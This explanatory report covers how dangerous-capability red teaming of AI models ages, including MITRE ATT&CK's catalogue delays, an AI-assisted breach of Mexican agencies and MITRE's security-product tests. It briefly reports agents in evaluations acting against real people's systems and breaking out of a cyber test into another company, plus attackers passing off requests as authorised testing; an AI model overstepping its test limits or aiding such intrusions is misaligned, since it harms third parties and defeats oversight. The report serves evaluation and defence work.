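# Keeping dangerous-capability red teaming current as attacker methods change

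## What dangerous-capability red teaming tests, and why the tests age

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Red teaming, a term AI developers took from the military and computer security, means testing a system by acting as an attacker would. In dangerous-capability testing, this mostly means using the model as an attacker would. Testers give it a criminal's task against a practice target and record how far it gets.

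Developers test their own models before release, and governments test them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 leading systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Specialist firms also test models. Irregular, for example, reported on an OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers increasingly rely on outsiders but often give them limited access to the model, limited information and little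 time.

Red-teaming results can determine whether a developer releases a model or continues developing it. Many developers have published a safety framework, a document that commits them to certain steps if a model has certain abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Under Meta's framework, a "high" risk rating means no release. Under OpenAI's, a "Critical" rating halts further development until safeguards and security reach a set standard. In cybersecurity, a model can receive that rating by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

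On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release, and a plan to open its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Companies made several similar decisions in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such decisions depend heavily on the quality of the test, because a developer can rule out almost any danger with a test that is easy or outdated.

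### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether the refusals, filters and monitoring around a released model stop users from accessing those capabilities. People use "red teaming" for both, sometimes in the same document. For example, AISI's glossary defines it as trying to draw dangerous capabilities out of a model, but AISI's list of methods uses the example of writing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards.

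Astra has been scored on both capability and safeguard tests. ExploitBench, a capability test, asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reported at launch that Astra scored 100% with its production safeguards off, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, a safeguard test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Ability and protection rose together in this case, but when AISI compared models, it found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In another AISI comparison, of two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the other's.

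Strictly speaking, dangerous-capability red teaming is only the capability test, which testers usually run with the safeguards off or on a version of the model with few refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from the developers' industry body, explains that they do this because even attackers with few resources can often get round refusals with a jailbreak or cheap retraining. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, attackers can remove the safeguards entirely. Because of this choice, a capability score does not measure what the public can do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives this caution about a successful break-in during an AISI test.

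### How testers build a test

Dangerous-capability red teaming begins with a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about who the attacker is, what skill, tools, money and methods they have, and what they want. For example, the attacker might be a lone fraudster who cannot program, pays for an ordinary chatbot subscription and wants office workers' passwords. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of risk it tracks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approves these models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that no third party validates them, so outdated assumptions may not be checked by anyone outside the company.

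Computer security has a stricter way of specifying the attacker, called adversary emulation, in which testers copy the recorded behaviour of a real, named attacker. For example, a bank might hire a team to attack its systems by repeating the steps that investigators saw a particular ransomware gang take. Such teams often describe the steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' aims and methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

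The steps form an attack chain, which runs from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. For instance, an attacker might send a deceptive email, steal a password, log in, search for the payroll server and copy a file. If one step fails and the attacker has no way round it, the attack fails, so a high score on one step is weak evidence of the ability to complete the whole chain.

How far a model gets also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. They can use tools, instructions, extra training and computing budget; a simple example is letting a model try a task ten times instead of once. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. A basic scaffold might pass the model's typed commands to a computer and return whatever appears on the screen.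 After AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyber tasks, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than without it. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. (That is uplift in writing the plan. Carrying it out is another matter.)

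A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is an example, since a more capable model could not score higher.

The Frontier Model Forum describes test designs that require increasing effort. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts think is holding attackers back. A threat simulation plays through a large part of the attack. Designs that require less effort rely more on someone's judgement about which parts of an attack are difficult, and that judgement can go out of date.

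### Four ways a test goes out of date

Suppose a developer wrote a bottleneck test in 2023 with a lone fraudster in mind. A chat model receives descriptions of 50 office workers and writes a phishing email to each, a message meant to trick the reader into giving up a password. Security trainers mark each email as convincing or not. A threat simulation instead tests an agent, a model in a scaffold that lets it act by itself. The agent receives a simulated company network and an instruction to steal the payroll file, and it has to manage the whole intrusion from the first email on. Both tests are reasonable when they are written.

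Attackers then adopt new methods. Once the fraudster hands the entire job to an agent instead of asking a chatbot for emails, the email test covers only one step of the fraud. The intrusion test holds up better until criminals start getting in through their victims' software suppliers. Its simulated network has no suppliers, so it can't test whether an agent could use that route. Updating tests to match attackers' methods can also create new risks. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live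 monitoring.

A test can also age while the attacker's method and budget stay the same, because the same money buys more. AISI's improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (units of text read or written) that its ordinary scaffold needed. For someone paying by the token, that cuts the price to about an eighth without changing the model. In the email test, the model still writes one draft per worker, while the fraudster can now afford a tool that reads each worker's public posts and rewrites the message many times. In the intrusion test, the agent stops at a budget that once looked generous. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited period for this reason, since users often find better techniques soon after a model's release. AISI acknowledges that its own figures may be too low because it often cannot retrain the models it tests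 and does not give them all the computing they could use.

Tests also age because models improve. Within a few model generations, every chatbot scores 50 out of 50 on the phishing emails, and the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer register improvement. Intrusion tests take longer to saturate. In December 2025, AISI still found models struggling with multi-stage attacks on a simulated network. A year later, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run. Some tests in a set can saturate before others. Irregular measured Astra at 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An average over the whole set would hide the fact that the network attack tasks can no longer register improvement while the evasion tasks still can.

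Finally, tests age because the target's defences change. Suppose the company replaces its passwords with physical security keys. A phishing email that steals an employee's password no longer gives the attacker access, but the email test still gives it full marks. The intrusion test has the same weakness if its network runs 2023 software and nobody monitors it, because real defenders also have new tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. It also describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber test in July 2026 and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Defences can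 also get weaker. If the company lets an AI assistant read and act on its staff's mail, a fraudster can target the assistant instead of a person, but the trainers' marks only measure how well an email would fool a person.

### Errors in both directions

A developer that relied on the email test could miss a dangerous increase in capability, because a model that can only write and a model that can run the whole intrusion both score 50 out of 50. If its safety framework required extra protection only when that score rose, the more capable model would not trigger it.

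The same test can also raise a false alarm. If every free chatbot can already write the email, a new model that scores 50 out of 50 adds nothing to what the fraudster has, and CSIS treats the risk a model adds as the thing to measure. The score would still alarm anyone who believes that writing the email is the hard part. OpenAI expects the safeguards on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work. That disruption may be justified to hold back a real danger, but not one that has passed.

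The Frontier Model Forum considers a missed danger worse than an unnecessary test. That seems right for any single test, but it is a weaker argument for keeping every old test running. Outside evaluators in particular have little time with a model, and time spent on an old test, such as one for phishing emails, leaves less for newer ones.

How current a test is depends on what triggers an update, how long the update takes, and who supplies the information. OpenAI, for example, updated ExploitBench because of suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. It replaced the old flaws with 20 serious ones that had become public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI published the results on 1 September, when the oldest flaw had been public for about three months at most. The information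 came from ordinary public disclosures of software flaws. These are a good source for new browser flaws, but a test writer who wants to know what attackers are now doing with AI models has to ask somebody who has watched them.

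## How MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques took in an AI-assisted breach in Mexico

People who have not seen an attack first-hand usually start with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". This keeps out invented threats, but it also means that MITRE adds every entry after the attack. Attackers who used AI to break into Mexican government agencies finished in mid-February 2026, and MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in October.

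### How ATT&CK is organised

ATT&CK has three matrices. Enterprise covers office and cloud networks, Mobile covers phones, and ICS covers industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and electrical substations. Each column of a matrix is a tactic, which is one of the attacker's aims, and the cells under it are techniques for achieving that aim. Many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, phishing is a technique for gaining initial access, and a phishing email with a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. In October 2026 the Enterprise matrix had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

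The same technique can serve several aims. "Valid Accounts" (logging in with somebody's real credentials) appears in four columns, because a working login can get an intruder in, keep them in, give them more privileges and make them look like staff. Rees warns in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security students, that the matrix is "not a strict timeline", since attackers skip columns and loop back. Someone building a test of a whole attack chain can therefore take the steps from ATT&CK but has to find their order elsewhere.

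ATT&CK also has entries for groups (named attackers), software (their tools and malware) and campaigns. MITRE defines a campaign as a set of intrusions over a particular period with common targets and objectives. One campaign entry covers the group APT41's intrusions into at least six US state government networks between May 2021 and February 2022. Each campaign's page lists the techniques the attackers used, with a sentence on how they used each one and a reference to the public report that described it.

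### What an entry needs

MITRE writes campaign entries from public reports and does not need to know who the attackers were. If nobody has attributed an intrusion, the entry refers to "threat actors", and if nobody has named it, MITRE gives it a number. Campaign C0015, for instance, is a five-day ransomware intrusion by unidentified attackers. Researchers thought the attackers were probably following a widely circulated criminal playbook, partly because of the mistakes they made.

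MITRE warns that a campaign page lists only the techniques described in open reporting, so it omits any that investigators missed or chose not to disclose. MITRE's rule also doesn't specify how well established a report must be, which mattered in the Mexican case. A detailed public account from one security company can be enough, even when the victim disputes it.

### When entries appear

MITRE adds most new material to ATT&CK in two large releases a year. It scheduled v18 for 28 October 2025, according to its *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*, then released v19 on 28 April 2026 and v20 on 13 October 2026. Smaller releases come in between, such as v19.1 and, in August 2026, v19.2.

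If useful attack reports came out evenly through the year, and MITRE could write each one up on the day it appeared, the delay before the next large release would still average about three months and could reach six. Reading each report and matching each action to a technique adds to that delay.

Each release also includes work other than adding recent attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes the biggest changes in v18 as defensive, with a new structure replacing the old advice on detecting each technique. The main change in v19, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), was to split one large Enterprise tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Only in v20 was expanded coverage of recent adversary activity the biggest change, according to that version's release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Even then, in the five and a half months between v19 and v20, the catalogue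 grew only from 178 groups to 182 and from 59 campaigns to 61. The two added campaigns are a tiny sample of what happened on the world's networks in that time.

### The Mexican breach, step by step

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers broke into nine Mexican federal and state agencies with the help of two commercial AI services, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the security company Gambit Security attributed the breach to a small group and counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations among the stolen data.

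Xcitium's *Claude Code Mexico Breach*, an analysis by another security company, dates the start of the breach to late December. The attackers reportedly kept presenting their requests to the AI as authorised security testing. Xcitium also notes that some of the organisations concerned denied the breach after technical checks found no intrusion or data transfer, and it advises treating the figures as the researchers' claims until there is independent forensic evidence. The publication dates are more certain than the size of the theft, and the delays depend only on those dates.

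| Step | Date | Days from first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | late December 2025 | about 60 before |
| Attack ends | mid-February 2026 | about 10 before |
| Gambit's first blog post | 24 February 2026 | 0 |
| Gambit's technical report | 10 April 2026 | 45 after |
| ATT&CK v19, without the campaign | 28 April 2026 | 63 after |
| ATT&CK v20, with the campaign | 13 October 2026 | 231 after |

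Gambit disclosed the breach quickly, within about ten days of the attack's end. The technical report took another 45 days. Victims often want such a delay so they can repair their systems before anyone else learns how the intruders got in. The report's date matters more to test writers, because they have to reproduce the attack and a blog post about millions of stolen records is of little use for that.

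Gambit published the technical report 18 days before v19 came out, but v19 did not include the Mexican campaign. MITRE was still working on the release when the report appeared. A list of the v19 changes kept by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with private companies, includes another AI campaign whose references carry the retrieval date 20 April, ten days after Gambit published. Eighteen days may have been too short to map the Mexican campaign properly, or MITRE may have already closed the list of new campaigns. MITRE did not add the campaign until v20, although v19.2 came out in August.

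The breach entered the catalogue 231 days after it was first disclosed, and 168 of those days (almost three quarters) fell between the releases of v19 and v20. The entry came about nine and a half months after the attack began, long enough for AI models to change a good deal. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra six weeks before v20 came out, so a tester who used the new entry as a template would be copying attackers who had worked with a much older model.

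### Two other campaigns

The other AI campaign, which MITRE added in v19, took about as long to enter the catalogue. In September 2025 an espionage group, probably linked to China, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, 16 days after the scheduled date of v18. MITRE added the case, which it lists as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign", 166 days after that account. It added the Mexican campaign 186 days after Gambit's technical report. Both delays are close to the length of one release cycle, as one would expect if a report that just misses a release waits for the next, though two cases are limited evidence.

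MITRE can add an attack to ATT&CK much faster when a release is coming soon. The new campaigns in v20 include attacks on US water utilities, more than 30 of them according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news report. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported that investigators suspected Iran-linked groups of a spree of attacks on US water systems. If these are the same attacks, which seems likely though MITRE's release notes give no dates for them, ATT&CK had an entry 54 days after that article. The fixed release calendar suits companies that build products on ATT&CK, but it means that how quickly an attack is added depends partly on when it happens.

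### What v20 added about AI

The Enterprise matrix gained five techniques and four sub-techniques in v20. Two of the new techniques are direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions that its owner would not want it to follow. The attacker either gives the instructions to the system directly, for example by typing into a company's chatbot, or hides them in something the system will read, such as a web page or an email. A third new technique, Anti-Automation Evasion, is in the Stealth column and has two sub-techniques. 三村 also lists data theft through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to bypass multi-factor login.

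Some of this closes a gap. In the earlier example of a company whose AI assistant reads staff mail, a fraudster who targets the assistant is using indirect prompt injection, which a tester can now look up under a standard name. Earlier releases already had entries for attackers who use AI as a tool. The security company SCYTHE highlighted "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services" among the additions in v19, and another sub-technique covers obtaining access to an AI system.

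Judging by their names and places in the matrix, none of the v20 additions describes an AI system that plans an intrusion and carries it from one stage to the next by itself. MITRE's entry for the September 2025 espionage campaign does describe such an attack in its opening summary, where human operators broke the work into tasks and Claude Code agents did most of it with little human involvement. But nearly all of the 26 rows in the entry's list of techniques would fit an ordinary human intruder, such as scanning networks, harvesting credentials, creating a hidden account and copying databases. Many rows use the wording that the adversary "used Claude Code to" do something the catalogue has covered for years. The row closest to describing orchestration is about servers that let the attackers coordinate several tools at once and keep track of the operation between sessions, and MITRE files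 it under compromised infrastructure.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in June 2026, when it found that ATT&CK had no identifiers for autonomous orchestration.

The campaign differed from an ordinary intrusion because the AI linked the techniques together. A test drawn only from the list of techniques would not measure that. A tester could turn each of the 26 rows into a separate exercise and see a model pass them all, without learning whether it could carry them out in sequence, notice when one had failed and find another way. A developer's threat model might have the same gap if the developer used ATT&CK as a checklist.

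### From a catalogue entry to an emulation plan

Computer security does have a format that puts the steps in order: the emulation plan, a written script for copying one attacker. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense keeps a public library of these plans. Its plan for FIN6, a criminal group known for stealing payment-card data from shops and hotels, shows how news of an attacker becomes something a tester can run.

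An emulation plan begins with an intelligence summary of who the group is, what it wants and which techniques public reports have attributed to it. The next part arranges those techniques into a flow of operations. The flow for FIN6 has two phases. The attackers first get into the network, explore it and gain higher privileges, and then they go after money, for instance by taking card data from tills or deploying ransomware. The last part is a script that gives the commands for each step and the ATT&CK technique that the step reproduces. A tester can follow the script by hand or feed a machine-readable version to software that runs the steps automatically. MITRE also bases its tests of commercial security products on such plans.

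The middle stage is the hard one, and MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, which presents an earlier plan for the espionage group APT3, explains why. Many threat reports analyse malware or describe how the attackers first got in, but few cover how attackers chain techniques together or what they do once they have hands-on access. MITRE filled the gap with a sample sequence based on general red-teaming experience. It also let testers behave broadly like APT3 without having its actual tools, and listed other ways to produce the same behaviour.

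So even a plan that copies a real attacker contains some guesswork, mostly about the order of events. This may not matter much for a human red team, because skilled testers will improvise sensibly. It matters more in a test of an AI agent, because a large part of what the tester wants to measure is the agent's ability to choose the next step, and a script that fixes every step in advance only measures whether the agent can follow it.

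### Why plans trail further behind

A campaign entry doesn't need a named attacker, but an emulation plan usually does, because it is meant to behave like a particular group. One published intrusion seldom reveals enough about a group's habits. Writing a plan requires attacks that somebody has detected, attributed and described in detail, preferably more than once.

Detection is often a quick step. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 16 days in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. These medians cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and they include many ransomware cases, in which the attackers announce themselves. Careful spies go unnoticed for much longer. MITRE lists Operation CuckooBees, a campaign to steal industrial secrets, as active from at least 2019 and still running in May 2022. A test that copied the group's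 methods as known at the start of 2022 would have omitted whatever the group had done undetected for up to three years.

Attributing attacks and writing them up then adds months or years. The security company FireEye described FIN6 publicly in April 2016, and the Center published its FIN6 plan in September 2020. That gap of more than four years overstates the normal delay, because the library only began in 2020 and the plan also drew on newer reports. But somebody has to choose the group, gather the reports, build the tools and check that the script works. MITRE said from the start that it would write plans only for a selection of ATT&CK groups that it thought would test defences in different ways.

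The Center later added a shorter format, the micro emulation plan, partly because a full plan takes skilled people and considerable preparation to run. A micro plan covers a few techniques that attackers commonly use together, such as planting a hidden page on a server (a web shell) and running commands through it. A defender can run one in minutes. Because many groups share the behaviour it copies, nobody has to identify a particular attacker before writing the plan, and it can be ready soon after the behaviour becomes common.

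A micro plan covers only a short stretch of an attack. It resembles the bottleneck assessments that AI developers use, while a full plan is closer to a threat simulation. Short plans are easier to keep current but worse at showing whether an attacker, or a model, can get from the first email to the payroll file. A team with limited time could reasonably use micro plans for new behaviours and keep a few full scenarios to test the whole chain, replacing parts of them as new reports come in.

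### Is MITRE right to wait?

MITRE has good reasons to demand evidence before adding an entry. Security teams have limited time and use ATT&CK to decide which attacks to look for. The Enterprise matrix already has more than 700 techniques and sub-techniques. If MITRE admitted attacks that experts only thought plausible, the list would have no clear limit, and vendors would have an incentive to propose attacks that their products stop. Every change also makes work for others. When MITRE split Defense Evasion in v19, SCYTHE told its readers to search their detection rules and documentation for the old name. People will accept that work when attackers are using a method, but probably not when it is hypothetical.

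References to public reports also let readers check an entry. In the Mexican case, they can see that the account began with one security company and weigh the denials against it. Waiting for publication did not settle that dispute. MITRE's rule requires an attack to have been publicly reported, but does not require several independent investigators to have confirmed it.

The rule leaves out attackers whom nobody catches, and with AI this probably biases the record towards those who rent a monitored model. Anthropic could describe the September 2025 campaign because the attackers ran it on Anthropic's own service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had logs to examine, and investigators would have seen only the traces left on the victims' networks, which might have looked like the work of a fast human team. A test writer who relies on a catalogue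 of published cases may therefore underestimate what people do with models that nobody monitors.

A newly invented method is missing from the catalogue for the same reason, until an attacker uses it and is caught, and someone writes up the attack. A defender deciding what to look for this week can tolerate that gap. It is a more serious problem in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because part of its purpose is to find out whether a new model makes possible an attack that has not happened yet, which incident reports cannot show.

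MITRE is probably right to wait, but waiting would be a mistake for test writers, who can use the underlying reports as they come out. A test writer who started from Gambit's technical report on 10 April had a 186-day lead over one who relied on v20. Test writers can also write scenarios for attacks nobody has yet observed, as long as they label them as hypothetical and keep the results separate from those for recorded methods. MITRE did much the same when it filled gaps in the APT3 plan from its own experience and told readers it had done so.

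On 30 October 2026, 17 days after v20, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of intruders who use agentic penetration-testing frameworks to attack at machine speed. In these frameworks, AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. If MITRE keeps to its usual schedule, its next large release, which could cover this method, will come around April 2027.

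## MITRE's security product tests and the limits of a scripted attacker

MITRE runs emulation plans itself in the ATT&CK Evaluations, its tests of commercial security products. It has held the main series, Enterprise, every year since 2019. Most entrants submit endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on a company's computers, alerts security staff to anything suspicious and can block it. Vendors enter voluntarily, and MITRE publishes all the results. Poireault (2026) writes in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the industry long treated the test as the gold standard. But the number of vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025, and by then the average score was almost 100%.

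### How a round works

Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that MITRE's intelligence analysts first choose the attackers from common threats and plan the intrusion. Developers build the attacker's tools and a victim network, and detection engineers work out what a good product should notice at each step. The process takes most of a year. MITRE (2024) announced that year's theme, ransomware and North Korean attacks on Apple computers, on 30 January and published the results in December.

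Vendors know roughly what the test will cover. Lemos reports in *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that MITRE gives them the technical scope and some information about the attackers, such as whether they work for a state. Lex Crumpton, the technical lead, says vendors don't know which techniques MITRE will pick from the scope document. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) still calls the test open-book. In a separate series for managed services, where the vendor's own staff watch the customer's network, MITRE tells vendors only the general category of threat.

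MITRE then runs the script against each product over several days. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that in 2024 MITRE tested detection first, gave vendors a day to change their settings and repeat steps they had missed, and then tested protection. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* argues that buyers should treat the repeat results as information only, because a real security team can't replay an attack.

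To test detection, MITRE divides the script into steps and sub-steps and records what the product reported at each one. An alert that explains how the attacker carried out a step counts for more than a record that something happened. To test protection, MITRE checks whether the product stops the attack, preferably before the attacker steals a password or secures a way back in. MITRE also began recording alert volume and false positives in 2024, because a product that raised an alarm at everything would never miss an attack. In MITRE's *CyberScoop* notice, William Booth, then the programme's general manager, reported that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

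Deciding what counts as a false positive also caused arguments. MITRE included switching off a firewall among its harmless actions, and one vendor objected that its customers' administrators would never do that.

### The 2025 round

The results MITRE (2025) published on 10 December covered two attackers, Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that tricks people into giving it access and then moves quickly through cloud systems, the rented computers on which many companies keep their data. Mustang Panda is a Chinese state espionage group that tries to stay hidden for a long time. This was the first time MITRE had tested products against an attack in the cloud, and the first time it had included reconnaissance, the ATT&CK tactic for an attacker's early information-gathering.

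Sophos, one of the vendors, describes both scripts in detail in *Game of clones* (2025). In the Scattered Spider script, an employee receives an email asking them to log in again and follows the link to a fake login page. The attackers steal the password and the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. They explore the office network, use the same session to enter the company's Amazon cloud account, create an administrator there and copy out business files.

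Sophos judged the test highly realistic. The malware in one Mustang Panda script started through the same chain of Windows programs as a sample described by the security company Trend Micro. Another part, in which the attackers use a programmer's text editor for remote access, followed a report from September 2024. MITRE published the results in December 2025, so a product could earn full marks for recognising a method that had been public for 15 months by then.

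The scripts also differed from real attacks in places. Scattered Spider has used malware that collects saved passwords, but its script included none. In the Mustang Panda script, the attackers went straight from the first computer to the domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts, without needing to steal a more powerful login. Sophos found this unusual, though possible if the first victim was an administrator.

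Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports seven protection tests. One consisted entirely of harmless activity, and three vendors (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) wrongly blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, on attackers who tamper with the trust between login systems, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from ordinary administration. Dropping it made the evaluation less realistic, since security staff face the same difficulty at work, but MITRE could not reliably score responses without being sure which were correct.

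### What a score of 100% means

Scores rose sharply as the field shrank. Techzine gives these figures:

| Year | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | below 50% for two thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | almost 100% on average |

Poireault gives 30 vendors for 2023. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warns against comparing results across years, because MITRE copies different attackers each time. Part of the rise in 2025 came from weaker vendors leaving, which would lift the average even if no product had improved. The test was close to saturation by 2025 and gave buyers little help in choosing.

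Vendors' claims about their scores also need careful reading. Sophos advertised 100% detection in 2025, with a footnote that the figure came from the run after configuration changes. Cybereason claimed perfect detection and protection with no false positives and no configuration changes, although Forrester lists it among the vendors that blocked harmless activity. Cybereason and Forrester may be counting different parts of the test. Cynet, which also sells a security product, points out that a vendor can claim to have detected every step while missing a third of the sub-steps, because a step counts as detected if any one of its sub-steps is detected.

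Products with similar scores can also be very different to use. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario in 2025, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Many of these were of low or medium importance, and the software may hide some of them, but an analyst reviewing alerts would still notice the difference.

Allie Mellen, a Forrester analyst, told buyers after the 2024 round not to trust claims of 100%. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes her reasons, which include selective reporting and settings unrealistic for a real company. According to Techzine, MITRE added background noise to the 2024 round to make the test more realistic, and some vendors responded by configuring their products to turn all kinds of noise into alerts. This improved their detection scores but would have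 made the products miserable to use.

### Why vendors left, and what MITRE changed

Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round on 13 June. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said the company wanted to put all its resources into its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave similar reasons that September.

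Taking part requires a lot of staff time, so the stated reason is credible but probably incomplete. Palo Alto Networks used the same announcement to advertise its results in other companies' tests, so it had not given up on outside testing. It also said it had detected everything in the previous two MITRE rounds, without delays or configuration changes, so by its own account it could only match its old score or do worse. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which still took part, was harsher in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He called the tests "vendor theater" on which companies spent heavily for publicity, and thought they had become outdated and too focused on individual computers.

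Clancy accepted part of the criticism. He told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE tries to make each test harder than the last and sometimes misjudges the balance. He also admitted that MITRE had let its yearly forum with vendors lapse, and promised to bring it back for 2026. Trifiletti attributes the changing number of entrants to the programme's "natural tempo". That explanation is hard to believe because the number fell by almost two thirds in three years.

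In February 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK and the Evaluations. The next month, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised in *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) that year's round would have a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results". These changes were a direct response to the dispute over 100% scores. In May, the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part in the round without adjusting its product for the scenario. MITRE had not published any results from the round by early December.

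Some of the vendors have joined a competing test. SE Labs, a British testing company, announced its PIVOT programme on 15 September 2026, with CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the entrants. Its testers imitate known hacking groups and follow each attack to the end, so buyers can see whether a product that detected an intruder also stopped them. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

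### What a scripted attacker can't do

Even with better scoring, the test's attacker would still follow a route that MITRE wrote months earlier. A real intruder who is blocked on one route looks for another. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that human testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gained control of the whole Windows domain at two organisations, one of which had detected and contained the initial intrusion. A scripted protection test would have counted that containment as a success for the defender and ended.

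A real intruder also has to choose targets. In one Mustang Panda script, the attackers ran only three commands to learn about the network before moving on. Sophos would expect a real attacker to explore more, although it acknowledged that running so few commands might reflect the group's stealth. The scriptwriters had built the network and already knew where the valuable files were. Searching creates activity that defenders can detect, so a script that skips it makes the attack easier and gives a product fewer chances to catch the attacker.

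A test that lasts a few days also cannot include an attacker who waits. An espionage group may leave a backdoor in a network and return months later, perhaps after the company has deleted the logs from the first visit. MITRE can test whether a product detects the backdoor being set up, but not whether anyone would connect it with activity half a year later.

Finally, the only new methods in a script are the ones its writers add, and MITRE does add a few. Its script ran remote commands through Amazon's cloud, and Sophos knew of no public report of Scattered Spider doing this in quite the same way, though the group had used the equivalent feature in Microsoft's cloud. This was a sensible guess about what the group could do next, but MITRE made it in advance, and the scripted attacker could not have come up with something else if a product had blocked it.

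These limits matter more for some attackers than for others. Sophos describes Mustang Panda as controlled and coordinated, and Scattered Spider as a loose collective whose methods change. One script can therefore represent Mustang Panda fairly well, but for Scattered Spider it is closer to a record of a single attack.

### How much a second and third option help

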